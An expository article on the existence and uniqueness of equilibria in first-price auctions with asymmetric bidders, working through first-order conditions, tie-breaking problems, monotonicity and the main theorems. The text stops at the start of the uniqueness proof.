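# Existence and uniqueness of equilibria in auctions with asymmetric bidders

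## The auction, the bidders and what counts as an equilibrium

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays their bid. Chen, Chen and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) that sellers of online display advertising use this format heavily.

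A bidder who offers everything the item is worth to them gains nothing by winning. A lower bid leaves a profit but wins less often, and how much less often depends on the rivals, who face the same choice. Since a 1961 paper by the economist William Vickrey, researchers have studied this choice using the idea of equilibrium, a set of bidding rules such that no bidder can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium has a formula when the bidders are statistically alike, but rarely when they differ, so researchers usually look for it by computer. This method relies on an equilibrium existing and being the only one, and researchers can sometimes prove both beforehand.

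### The model

A seller offers one item to two or more bidders. Bidder i has a value vᵢ for it, the most they would be willing to pay. A bidder who wins with a bid of b receives a payoff of vᵢ − b, and a bidder who loses receives zero. When the highest bids are equal, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner, usually by lot. (Ties look like a detail, but they are the main obstacle to proving that an equilibrium exists.)

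Values are private: each bidder knows their own and would not revise it on learning what the others know. They are independent, so one bidder's value gives no information about anyone else's. Bidder i's value is drawn from a distribution Fᵢ, where Fᵢ(v) is the probability that the value is at most v. The derivative Fᵢ′ is the density, and the support is the range of values the distribution can produce. Everyone knows all the distributions. The auction is symmetric if the distributions are identical and asymmetric otherwise, as when one company is known to have a much larger market share than its competitor.

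A bid function gives a bidder's bid for each value they might have. A set of bid functions, one per bidder, is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each bidder's bid maximises their expected payoff at every value they might have, given the other bidders' bid functions. To calculate this expected payoff, the bidder averages over the rivals' unknown values and takes their bid functions as fixed.

### Two bidders who are alike

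Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work through the standard benchmark, in which two bidders have values uniform on [0,1]. In equilibrium each bids half their value.

If the rival bids half their value, the rival's bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b. The expected payoff is (v − b)·2b, which peaks at b = v/2, so the best response is also to bid half one's value. Bidding above 1/2 would only raise the price. A bidder with a value of 0.8 therefore bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 0.32.

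The check proves that this pair of bid functions is an equilibrium. It does not rule out other equilibria, but Roughgarden and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Chawla and Hartline that the equilibrium of a symmetric first-price auction is unique. With n bidders and uniform values, each bids (n − 1)/n of their value, so ten bidders would each bid 90% of their value.

Other distributions have a formula too. Kaplan and Zamir (2014), in *Advances in Auctions*, a survey, credit it to Riley and Samuelson, who published it in 1981. For two bidders with a common distribution F it is

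b(v) = v − (1/F(v)) ∫ F(s) ds,

with the integral running from the bottom of the support up to v. In words, each bidder bids what they expect the rival's value to be, given that it is lower than their own.

### Two bidders who differ

Now let F₁ and F₂ be different, and suppose both bid functions are smooth and strictly increasing. It helps to work with the inverse bid functions, so let v₁(b) be the value at which bidder 1 bids b, and v₂(b) the value at which bidder 2 bids b.

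If bidder 2 has value v and bids b, they win when bidder 1's value lies below v₁(b), which happens with probability F₁(v₁(b)). Their expected payoff is

(v − b) · F₁(v₁(b)).

At the best bid the derivative with respect to b is zero:

(v − b) · F₁′(v₁(b)) · v₁′(b) − F₁(v₁(b)) = 0.

In equilibrium the bidder who chooses b has the value v = v₂(b). Substituting that and rearranging gives the first of the two conditions below, and the same steps for bidder 1 give the second:

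F₁′(v₁(b)) v₁′(b) / F₁(v₁(b)) = 1 / (v₂(b) − b)

F₂′(v₂(b)) v₂′(b) / F₂(v₂(b)) = 1 / (v₁(b) − b)

These are the first-order conditions. At the best bid, the percentage rate at which a higher bid raises the chance of winning (the left side) equals the percentage rate at which it reduces the profit from winning (the right side).

The equations also need boundary conditions, which Fibich and Gavious (2003) state in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* for bidders whose value distributions share one support. A bidder with the lowest possible value bids exactly that value, and all bidders with the highest possible value submit the same bid. This top bid is unknown in advance, so it has to be solved for along with the bid functions.

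In the symmetric case the two inverse functions are the same, so the conditions reduce to one equation. In terms of the bid function, it is (b(v)F(v))′ = vF′(v), and integrating both sides gives the formula above. When the distributions differ, each equation contains both unknown functions, each as the argument of its own distribution function, and neither equation can be integrated without already knowing the solution to the other. Fibich and Gavious write that such systems have no explicit solution "except for very simple models".

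Uniform distributions are the best-known exception. Take values on [0,1] for bidder 1 and on [0,2] for bidder 2. The conditions become

v₁′(b)(v₂(b) − b) = v₁(b) and v₂′(b)(v₁(b) − b) = v₂(b).

Adding them produces an exact derivative on each side, (v₁v₂)′ = (b(v₁ + v₂))′, so v₁v₂ = b(v₁ + v₂) plus a constant. The constant is zero because both bidders bid zero at a value of zero. At the top bid the values are 1 and 2, so 2 = 3b and the top bid is 2/3. Substituting back leaves one equation in one unknown, with the solution

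v₁(b) = 2b / (1 + ¾b²) and v₂(b) = 2b / (1 − ¾b²).

Bidder 1, the weaker bidder, bids more aggressively. At a value of 1, bidder 1 bids about 0.67 and bidder 2 about 0.43. The item can therefore go to the bidder who values it less. For example, bidder 2 with a value of 1.2 bids 0.49 and loses to bidder 1 with a value of 0.9, who bids 0.55.

The solution above dates from the 1960s and requires both supports to start at the same point. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, extended it to any two uniform distributions, a problem that Vickrey had written in 1961 "resists solution by analytical methods". Even for uniform distributions, their general formulas contain exponential terms. For most other distributions, the options are numerical computation and approximations such as those of Fibich and Gavious, which are formally valid only when the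 bidders are nearly alike.

### Random bids

A pure strategy is a bid function that assigns one bid to each value. A mixed strategy assigns each value a probability distribution over bids, and the bidder draws a bid from it. Some auctions have equilibria only in mixed strategies, such as an example in Kaplan and Zamir's survey with two bidders, each with a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

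In equilibrium, the two bidders cannot each make a fixed bid when their value is 1. If the bids were equal and below 1, either bidder could gain by bidding slightly more and no longer sharing the win. If both bids were 1, the bidders would earn nothing, while either could earn about 1/2 by bidding just above zero and beating a rival whose value is 0. If the bids differed, the higher bidder could bid less and still win.

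There is an equilibrium in which each high-value bidder draws a bid at random between 0 and 1/2, with probability b/(1 − b) of drawing b or less. Against such a rival, any bid b in this range wins with probability 1/(2(1 − b)) and earns 1/2 on average, so the bidder has no reason to stop randomising.

Asymmetry changes the mixture in ways that are hard to predict. *Asymmetric Auctions with Discretely Distributed Valuations* (Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci, 2024) solves such cases under a tie-breaking rule that favours the bidder with the higher value. Suppose bidder 1 has a value of 1 with probability 3/4 and bidder 2 has a value of 1 with probability 1/2. By the paper's formula, bidder 1 then bids zero a third of the time when its value is 1.

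When values are continuously distributed, their spread makes each bid unpredictable to rivals even if bidders don't randomize. Most researchers studying this case look for pure strategies in which higher values lead to higher bids.

### Bidding above one's value, and the minimum bid

The definition of equilibrium allows a bidder to bid more than the item is worth to them. Such a bid is weakly dominated, meaning that it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Bidding one's value is such an alternative, since it earns zero win or lose. A bid above value also earns zero if it loses the auction, but it loses money if it wins.

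Theorists therefore often adopt a no-overbidding rule, which assumes that no bidder bids above their own value. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, make it their first assumption. Without the rule, a bidder who is certain to lose can overbid at no cost, and the winner still has to beat that bid. Kaplan and Zamir (2011), in *Multiple Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, used such bids to construct an auction that has several equilibria when the rule is dropped.

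The seller may also set a minimum bid, or reserve price, below which no bid counts. This changes where the bid functions start and occasionally makes them simpler. Kaplan and Zamir's 2007 paper includes a family of auctions with linear bid functions. In one of them, the minimum bid is 2, bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,4] and bidder 2's is uniform on [3,5]. Bidder 1 stays out if his value v is below 2 and otherwise bids v/2 + 1, while bidder 2 bids v/2 + 1/2. Both bidders' bids range from 2 to 3. According to the paper, asymmetric bidders can have linear bid functions only when there is a minimum bid.

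### Almost an equilibrium

A computer seldom returns an exact equilibrium, so researchers measure how far off its answer is, usually by utility loss. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) defines utility loss as the gap between what a bidder would earn from a best response and what they earn from the proposed strategy. In an equilibrium, this gap is zero for every bidder. If no bidder's gap exceeds a small stated amount ε, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium.

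The gap can be measured for a bidder who already knows their value (ex interim) or averaged over all the values they might have (ex ante). *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) keeps this distinction throughout. In the symmetric benchmark, suppose both bidders bid two thirds of their value instead of half. A bidder with value v then earns v²/3, while the best response, v/2, would earn 3v²/8. The loss is v²/24, which is at most about 0.042 ex interim and averages about 0.014 ex ante. These bids are a third higher than the equilibrium bids, so bids can be far from any equilibrium even when the utility loss is small.

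### Why existence and uniqueness come first

We derived the first-order conditions by assuming that an equilibrium in smooth, increasing bid functions exists. Reny and Zamir (2002), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, explain that they prove existence because the analysis through first-order conditions "is vacuous" without an equilibrium.

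In the auction with values of 0 and 1, a program that considers only definite bids cannot find an equilibrium, because none exists in such bids. Suppose the program lets the two high-value bidders take turns responding to each other. Each outbids the other by a small step until the bids reach about 1/2. It is then more profitable to drop to just above zero and win only against a low-value rival, and the bids start to climb again. More computing time would not help, but an observer who did not know that there was no equilibrium to find might well blame the step size. A search can also fail in a game that does have an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues describe the difficulty of computing equilibria with independent private values as "wide open", so a failed run is weak evidence that no equilibrium exists.

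When an auction has several equilibria, a program can find one without revealing that there are others. The utility loss is close to zero and the answer really is an equilibrium, but the check only compares each bidder's strategy with that bidder's alternatives while the rivals' strategies stay fixed. The result would be the same however many other equilibria existed. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) describes Neural Pseudogradient Ascent, a learning algorithm that trains neural networks by having them play against one another. It has found equilibria in asymmetric auctions, in games with multiple equilibria, and in two-sided markets with infinitely many, so its success in a new auction does not show that the equilibrium is unique. A seller who used the result to predict revenue or choose a minimum bid could be relying on one of several possible outcomes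 without knowing it.

Repeating the search from other starting points may find a second equilibrium, but even if every run agrees, there could still be another. A uniqueness theorem rules this out for the auctions that meet its conditions. Bernard Lebrun gives this practical motive for *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium in First Price Auctions* (1999). Researchers were already computing numerical estimates of equilibria, and once they had found one, a proof of uniqueness would spare them "the effort to look for other equilibria".

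## Establishing that an equilibrium exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, as long as the players may randomise. An auction is such a game if bidders have finitely many possible values and must bid in whole cents up to some maximum. But auction theorists usually allow any bid, because they differentiate with respect to the bid to derive the first-order conditions. Nash's theorem extends to a continuum of actions if payoffs change continuously with the actions, but in a first-price auction, as *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) explains, a bidder's payoff jumps at the highest rival bid. If the item is worth 2 and the highest rival bid is 1, raising a bid from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the payoff from 0 to 0.99.

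### The problem with ties

Suppose everyone knows that one bidder has a value of 1 and the other a value of 2. The seller breaks ties with a fair coin, and nobody bids above their own value. If the weaker bidder bids 1, the stronger bidder can match that bid and earn 1/2 on average, or bid slightly more and win for certain. A bid of 1.1 earns 0.9, and a bid of 1.01 earns 0.99. For any bid above 1, another bid closer to 1 earns more, so the stronger bidder has no best response, as Maskin and Riley (2000) point out for this case in *Equilibrium in Sealed High Bid Auctions*. The same happens if the weaker bidder makes any other fixed bid, so the auction has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

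One repair is to break ties in favor of the stronger bidder. Both then bid 1, and the stronger bidder wins and earns 1. The stronger bidder would lose the auction by bidding less, and the weaker bidder could win only by overpaying.

The other repair keeps the coin and lets the weaker bidder randomise. Suppose they draw a bid uniformly between 0.9 and 1 while the stronger bidder bids exactly 1. The stronger bidder wins with certainty and earns 1. Lowering the bid by x, up to 0.1, raises the profit from winning to 1 + x but cuts the chance of winning to 1 − 10x, so the expected profit falls below 1. The weaker bidder loses with every bid below 1 and gains nothing by bidding 1, so they have no reason to stop randomising.

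Private information can spread out the bids even when no bidder randomises. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example in which the weaker bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and they bid their full value. A rival with a value of 2 who bids b ≤ 1 then has an expected payoff of (2 − b)b, which is highest at b = 1. Bidding more than 1 only raises the price they pay. This spread is why ties cause much less trouble when values have continuous distributions.

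### When randomising does not help

Maskin and Riley's 2000 paper also gives an example of an auction that has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, when ties are broken at random. Bidder 2's value is 1. Bidder 1's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only bidder 1 knows which.

No winning bid can exceed 1, because bidder 2 would lose money by winning with a bid above 1, and bidder 1 can therefore win for certain by bidding a fraction more than 1. Suppose some winning bids are below 1, and let b be the bottom of their range. Both bidders then expect a positive profit at every value, since a bid between b and 1 sometimes wins, so neither will make a bid that has almost no chance of winning. A bid at the bottom of the range has a real chance only if the rival bids exactly b with positive probability, so both must bid b with positive probability. But then at least one of them would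 gain by bidding slightly more and breaking the tie.

The remaining possibility is that the winning bid is always 1, which requires at least one bidder to bid 1 every time. If bidder 2 does so, bidder 1 again has no best bid when their value is 2, because there is no lowest number above 1. If only bidder 1 does so, bidder 2 sometimes bids less. Spreading out bidder 2's losing bids can sustain an equilibrium when bidder 1's value is known to be 2, but here bidder 1 sometimes has a value of 1 and could then profit from bidding less too.

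Changing the tie-breaking rule still gives an equilibrium. Maskin and Riley have the tied bidders compete in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid on top of the original bid. In the example, everyone bids 1. In the tie-break, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0 and a bidder with a value of 2 bids a positive amount, so the latter always wins and still pays only 1.

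According to the same paper, this type of failure also does not arise if the minimum bid is at least as high as every bidder's lowest possible value, or if those lowest values are all zero. With a minimum bid of 1 in the example, bidder 2 can stay out and bidder 1 can bid 1 whatever their value.

*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) describes random tie-breaking as the standard rule in this literature and the second-price tie-break as mainly a device for proofs. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019) uses the second-price tie-break with discrete values to guarantee that there is an equilibrium to compute.

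### Why higher values lead to higher bids

Most existence proofs show that a monotone equilibrium exists, meaning one in which a bidder never bids less when their value is higher. This narrows the search from all possible bid functions to a much smaller and better-behaved set. A property called single crossing justifies this restriction.

Take two bids, b and a higher bid b′, and let P(b) and P(b′) be their chances of winning. With independent private values, these chances do not depend on the bidder's own value v. The advantage of the higher bid is

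(v − b′)P(b′) − (v − b)P(b).

As v rises, the advantage of the higher bid b′ over the lower bid b grows at the rate P(b′) − P(b), which cannot be negative. So if the higher bid is at least as good at one value, it is at least as good at every higher value. This property is called single crossing because the advantage can cross zero only once, from below. Maskin and Riley's 2000 paper extends the argument to risk-averse bidders. The argument applies only to bids that have a chance of winning, since the bids of a bidder who is sure to lose need not follow any pattern.

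Correlation between values can make bidding non-monotone. In an example from the same paper, each of two bidders has a value of 0, 3 or 6. A bidder with a value of 3 knows that the rival's value is also 3, while a bidder with a value of 6 knows that the rival's value is 0. In the only equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 3 bids 3, and a bidder with a value of 6 bids 0 because the rival stays out.

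To exclude such cases, theorists often assume that the bidders' information is affiliated. Roughly, this means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Independent values satisfy the condition too.

### Solving the differential equations

The most direct way to prove existence is to show that the first-order conditions have a solution and that the solution is an equilibrium.

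The second step is short with independent private values. Suppose inverse bid functions v₁ and v₂ solve the equations, and bidder 2 has a value of v. The percentage rate at which this bidder's expected payoff changes with the bid b is

1/(v₂(b) − b) − 1/(v − b).

The first term comes from the improved chance of winning and the second from the reduced profit. When b is below the bid the solution prescribes, v₂(b) is less than v and the expression is positive; when b is above it, the expression is negative. The payoff therefore increases until b reaches the prescribed bid and decreases after that, so no other bid gives the bidder a higher payoff.

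Showing that a solution exists is harder, because the top bid is unknown and the solution has to satisfy conditions at both ends. In the earlier example with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], we could find the top bid with a little algebra. For most distributions we can't, so the proof has to show that a suitable top bid exists without calculating it. One way is to show that the solution changes continuously with the candidate top bid, and that it misses the condition at the lower end in one direction when the candidate is too high and in the other when it is too low.

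Lebrun (1999), in *First price auctions in the asymmetric N bidder case*, uses differential equations to prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of bidders. He first shows that every equilibrium is essentially pure and that its inverse bid functions solve a system of differential equations with boundary conditions.

Maskin and Riley remark at the end of their 2003 paper on uniqueness that their argument also proves existence for independent private values. They assume that the distributions are smooth, with positive densities, and that the lowest value has positive probability. A minimum bid slightly above the lowest value can replace the last assumption. For three or more bidders, they also assume that everyone has the same highest possible value and that attitudes to risk meet certain conditions, which risk-neutral bidders satisfy.

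These assumptions are more restrictive than those of the methods below, but the proof gives the equations that a numerical solver will use. Lebrun's result shows that every equilibrium satisfies these equations, so solving them does not exclude equilibria of some other form.

### Making the bid grid finer

Another approach is to restrict bidders to a finite set of bids, find an equilibrium, and then let the gaps between bids shrink to zero. In *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, Athey (2001) turned this into a general method for proving that pure-strategy equilibria exist.

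When bids are restricted to a finite grid, a monotone bid function is a step function, so it can be described by a list of the values at which the bidder moves up to the next bid. Athey calls these values jump points. With four possible bids, there are three jump points. The search for an equilibrium is then a search among such lists.

Athey then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each bidder's set of best responses to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two optimal lists must also be optimal. Single crossing ensures this. Suppose a bidder has two possible bids and can optimally switch to the higher one at a value of either 0.3 or 0.5. The bidder must then be indifferent between the two bids for values from 0.3 to 0.5, so switching at 0.4 is also optimal. An equilibrium in monotone pure strategies therefore exists on every finite grid, provided that values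 have continuous distributions.

Next, the grid becomes finer. A bounded sequence of monotone functions has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function, so the equilibria on successive grids have a limit, at least along a subsequence. The problem is that ties might appear in the limit. For example, two bidders who bid 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/n on the nth grid never tie, but in the limit both bid 0.5. With private values, however, a bidder who expected to tie at a profitable bid could gain by bidding slightly more. A fine enough grid would have contained that higher bid, so the bidder would already have used it.

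Athey's theorem allows bidders to have different distributions, including different supports, and to face different minimum bids. Proving existence then only requires checking single crossing for one bidder at a time. Athey also suggests using the construction as an algorithm, since solvers for the differential equations can be unreliable. Reny's *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* later generalised the result by replacing convexity with a weaker property, and applied it to auctions that sell several units to risk-averse bidders.

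Maskin and Riley's 2000 proof also uses grids but starts with finitely many values, where ties are a serious obstacle. They first imagine an auction in which a tie goes to the bidder who expects to gain the most from winning. No seller could run this auction, because the rule depends on bidders' private information, but it has a monotone equilibrium. Maskin and Riley show how to reproduce its outcome with the second-price tie-break, in which a bidder who would gain from winning makes a positive offer and the others offer zero. They then extend the result to continuously distributed values, and finally show that the bids are still best responses when the seller breaks ties at random.

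### Keeping bidders off each other's bids

Single crossing is harder to establish when a bidder's information is also related to what the others know or to what the item is worth to them. In these settings, theorists call a bidder's private information a signal, which need not be the bidder's value. Reny and Zamir consider three or more asymmetric bidders whose signals are affiliated and whose values may depend on one another's signals. Earlier theorems did not cover this combination, and they show that single crossing can fail in this case in exactly two ways.

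It can fail when both of the bids being compared lose money. In their example, bids of 5 and 6 each lose 1 on average when bidder 1's signal is low. When the signal is high, the bid of 5 loses 2/3 and the bid of 6 loses 5/6, so the higher signal makes the lower bid the better of the two. This failure doesn't matter, because the bidder can stay out and lose nothing.

The more serious failure involves ties. In this example the item is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is high and nothing otherwise. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 120 on a high signal and zero on a low one. Among bids of 0, 120 and 167, the best for bidder 1 is 167 when their own signal is low and 120 when it is high, because a high signal makes bidder 3 more likely to bid 120 and tie with bidder 1. When the item is worthless, this lowers the chance that a bid of 120 wins from 3/4 to 2/3. When the item is valuable, the chance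 falls by less, from 5/12 to 7/18. The average profit from bidding 120 therefore rises from 0 to 2, while bidding 167 earns an average of 1 with either signal.

Reny and Zamir prevent such ties by giving each bidder a separate set of permitted bids. One bidder might have to bid an even number of cents and another an odd number. The only option they share is to stay out. Single crossing then holds for every comparison that matters, so a monotone equilibrium exists by Athey's fixed-point argument. Reny and Zamir also require bidders with very low signals to stay out, so that every actual bid has some chance of winning. As the grids of permitted bids become finer, the range of signals subject to this requirement shrinks to nothing.

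Reny and Zamir still have to exclude ties in the limit, and outbidding a tied rival is no longer an obvious improvement, because the extra wins may come when the others' signals are bad. Under random tie-breaking, a tied bidder already wins a large share of the ties with few rivals, which tend to be the bad cases. A slightly higher bid therefore raises the chance of winning most in ties with many rivals, when the news about the item is better. Reny and Zamir prove that the benefit of the higher bid outweighs the cost, but this does not hold under every tie-breaking rule.

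The theorem requires each bidder to have a one-dimensional signal, and the signals must be affiliated and have a positive joint density. A bidder's payoff from winning must rise with their own signal and must not fall when another bidder's signal rises. The bidders may be risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the seller may set a different minimum bid for each.

Independent private values satisfy these conditions whenever the distributions are bounded and no single value has positive probability. The theorem applies if we define a bidder's signal as the percentile of their value, because percentiles are uniform on [0,1] whatever the original distribution, and a higher percentile always means a higher value. The supports may differ, overlap only partly or contain gaps. We therefore know that the standard asymmetric auction has an equilibrium without having to compute one.

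The argument fails if a value has positive probability, as in Maskin and Riley's example with values of 1 and 2, because a range of percentiles then shares that value. Some such auctions still have equilibria. In one described by Jin and Lu, bidder 1's value is always 1 and bidder 2's is uniform on [0,1]. Bidder 1 randomises in every equilibrium of this auction. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 randomises between 1/2 and 3/4, and bidder 2 bids 1 − 1/(4v) at values v above 1/4. Jin and Lu also cite a 1996 result by Lebrun that every set of value distributions has an equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule.

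### General theorems for discontinuous games

Some existence theorems deal directly with jumps in payoffs, without relying on single crossing. Athey mentions one that Philip Reny published in 1999, based on a condition called better-reply security. Roughly, the condition requires that whenever a set of strategies is not an equilibrium, some player has an alternative that gives them more than their payoff from those strategies, or their limiting payoff from nearby ones, even if the others change their play slightly. In an auction, a bidder facing a profitable tie can often secure such a gain by bidding a little more.

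Another approach solves for the tie-breaking rule along with the bidders' strategies. *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2002) proves that a solution exists for a broad class of games if bidders also report their private information and the rule may depend on those reports. The solution must give bidders no incentive to lie.

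Such a rule would be awkward in practice, but in a 2005 paper Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels used the theorem to prove that equilibria exist without it in a wide class of private-value auctions. They showed that ties have zero probability in the solution, so the same strategies form an equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule. However, Reny and Zamir point out that this equilibrium may involve randomising, and bids need not rise with values. A solver that searches only for increasing bid functions could therefore miss it.

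In *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions*, Govindan and Wilson avoid having to break ties by first studying an auction in which every bidder who makes the highest bid receives a copy of the item. Their result permits mixed strategies and allows private values with any form of correlation, as long as the joint density is positive and continuous.

### Where existence or monotone bidding fails

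The known failures outside the discrete case involve information richer than one independent private value per bidder. Reny and Zamir give two examples in which an equilibrium exists but bidding is not monotone.

One example is a first-price auction with private values and two-dimensional signals. Bidders 2 and 3 always have the same value and know it, so competition drives both to bid that value. Bidder 1 has a value of 6 and also sees a public signal. When the public signal is low, the rivals' common bid is uniformly distributed over the ranges from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Bidder 1's best response is to bid 3, which always wins and earns 3. When the public signal is high, the rivals bid 7 wherever they would have bid between 2 and 3. Beating a bid of 7 would cost bidder 1 more than the item is worth, so bidder 1 bids 1, wins half the time and earns 2.5 on average. The higher signal therefore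 leads bidder 1 to bid less. Some signals in this example are discrete or perfectly correlated, and Reny and Zamir only conjecture that a smooth version would behave in the same way.

The other example is a second-price auction with one-dimensional signals. Bidder 1's value is their own signal, 1 or 2, plus bidder 2's signal, 0 or 4. Bidders 2 and 3 have private values equal to their signals and bid those values. Bidder 3's signal is 0 when bidder 1's is 1, and 3 when bidder 1's is 2. When bidder 1's signal is 1, their value always exceeds the highest rival bid by 1, so they bid above 4 to be sure of winning. When bidder 1's signal is 2, bidder 3 bids 3. Winning is then unprofitable on average for bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is 0 more than two thirds of the time, so bidder 1 bids less than 3. This equilibrium uses only undominated strategies, and no equilibrium in undominated strategies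 is monotone.

An equilibrium may not exist when a signal that raises one bidder's value lowers another's. Jackson, Simon and colleagues consider a first-price auction in which each bidder's signal is uniform on [0,1] and the item is worth 5, plus the bidder's own signal, minus four times the rival's. They originally claimed that no equilibrium exists under any tie-breaking rule that ignores the signals. *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"* (2004) withdraws part of this claim after Andreas Blume found a counterexample.

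In Blume's equilibrium, bidder 1 wins all ties and bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Bidder 1 bids 3.5 if their signal is at least 0.5 and slightly less otherwise, because the item is worth 3 plus their signal to them on average. Bidder 2 gains from winning when bidder 1's signal is low, since the item is then worth at least 4 to bidder 2 on average, but would lose money by outbidding bidder 1 when the signal is high. The original claim remains true if both bidders have some chance of winning a tie. The supplement also proves that a slightly modified auction, which occasionally offers a second item, has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores the signals.

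Maskin and Riley's theorem and Reny and Zamir's both require that a higher signal for one bidder never lowers the item's value to another. This requirement always holds with private values, but it fails in these auctions, so neither theorem applies.

Jackson (2005; journal version 2009) showed in *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* that an equilibrium can fail to exist even without such a conflict. Each bidder's value is a weighted average of a private part, which they know, and a common part, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Most bidders learn the common part, but a few receive an uninformative signal. If uninformed bidders are rare enough and the possible values of the private part are close enough together, a second-price auction has no symmetric equilibrium and no equilibrium in undominated strategies.

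The difficulty is finding a bid for an uninformed bidder whose private part is zero. If there are two bidders and this one wins at a moderate price, the rival almost certainly knows that the common part is 0, so the item is worth very little. The uninformed bidder should therefore bid nearly zero. But among bids that low, only another uninformed bidder could make a positive bid. Winning against such a rival does not suggest that the common part is 0, and the item is worth much more than the price. Each uninformed bidder therefore wants to outbid the other, so no bid satisfies both considerations.

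Equilibria in dominated strategies exist, such as one in which one bidder bids very high and everyone else bids zero. Jackson left open whether an equilibrium exists in first-price auctions with these values. Restricting bids to a finite grid would restore an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but that equilibrium might depend heavily on the grid.

### Which theorem applies

The table assumes a first-price auction of one item with random tie-breaking and a continuum of bids unless it states otherwise.

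| Features of the auction | Where to find the theorem | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent private values, bounded continuous distributions, any supports | Athey; Reny and Zamir | A pure, monotone equilibrium |
| The same, with a different minimum bid for each bidder | Athey; Reny and Zamir | A pure, monotone equilibrium |
| Independent private values, smooth distributions, lowest value with positive probability | Maskin and Riley (2003), with extra conditions for three or more bidders | An equilibrium that solves the differential equations |
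| Finitely many private values, independent or affiliated, risk-neutral or risk-averse bidders | Maskin and Riley (2000) | A monotone equilibrium, possibly mixed, with the second-price tie-break; random ties can leave none |
| Affiliated one-dimensional signals, values that never fall when a rival's signal rises | Reny and Zamir | A pure, monotone equilibrium |
| Private values with any correlation, positive continuous joint density | Govindan and Wilson | An equilibrium, possibly mixed and not monotone |
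| Values that fall when a rival's signal rises | Jackson and colleagues (2002) | A solution if the tie-breaking rule can depend on reported signals; fixed rules can leave none |
| Values with private and common parts, separate information about each | None for a continuum of bids and random ties; Jackson gives the second-price counterexample | Nothing in general; the first-price case was open when Jackson wrote |

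## Establishing that the equilibrium is unique

A bidder who is sure to lose can often change their bid without affecting anyone, so an auction may have many equilibria that differ only in bids that never win. In uniqueness theorems for first-price auctions, these equilibria count as the same.

Maskin and Riley (2003) give an example with more than one equilibrium. The weaker bidder's value s is uniform on [0,1], and the stronger bidder's value is uniform on [3,4]. The stronger bidder always bids 1 in both of the equilibria they describe, while the weaker bidder bids s in one and s² in the other.

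Both are easy to check. If the weaker bidder bids s, a bid of b below 1 wins with probability b. A stronger bidder with value v then has an expected payoff of (v − b)b, which rises up to b = 1 because v is at least 3. If the weaker bidder bids s², the same bid wins with probability √b, and the expected payoff (v − b)√b also rises up to b = 1. The weaker bidder cannot gain in either case, since winning would cost at least 1.

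The losing bids still have to be high enough that the stronger bidder doesn't gain by bidding less than 1. If the weaker bidder bid s³, a stronger bidder with a value of 3 would earn about 2.04 by bidding 0.75, but only 2 by bidding 1. The weaker bidder can bid s raised to any power between 1 and 2, so there are infinitely many equilibria, but the stronger bidder wins and pays 1 in all of them.

Maskin and Riley therefore use "unique" only for bids at or above the lowest winning bid, which is 1 in this example. In their 2007 paper on uniform distributions, Kaplan and Zamir instead assume that a bidder with no chance of winning bids their value.

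### The conditions for two bidders

Maskin and Riley's theorem applies to independent private values. Each distribution must be smooth and have a bounded support with a positive density throughout. Maskin and Riley conjecture that there would be a continuum of asymmetric equilibria if the supports were unbounded.

One of the three further conditions in their theorem for two bidders is the no-overbidding rule. Kaplan and Zamir later showed that other equilibria appear without this rule.

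Another condition is single crossing, which means that a small increase in the bid reduces the payoff from winning by a smaller percentage for a bidder with a higher value. For a risk-neutral bidder with value v and bid b, this percentage is proportional to 1/(v − b), which falls as v rises. Risk-averse bidders also satisfy the condition if their utility depends only on v − b.

The remaining condition, also used in their existence proof, is that each bidder's lowest possible value has positive probability or there is a minimum bid slightly above it. To see why a minimum bid is enough, suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and the minimum bid is 0.1. Each bidder then has a 10% chance of having a value too low to take part. For the rival, this is the same as facing a bidder who has a 10% chance of having a value of exactly 0.1.

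The theorem also rules out an equilibrium in which two identical bidders bid differently, one aggressively and the other cautiously, each in response to the other.

### Why two equilibria cannot have different top bids

The proof must cover every possible equilibrium, including those with random bids, jumps or kinks, so it first shows that the first-order conditions hold in all of them.

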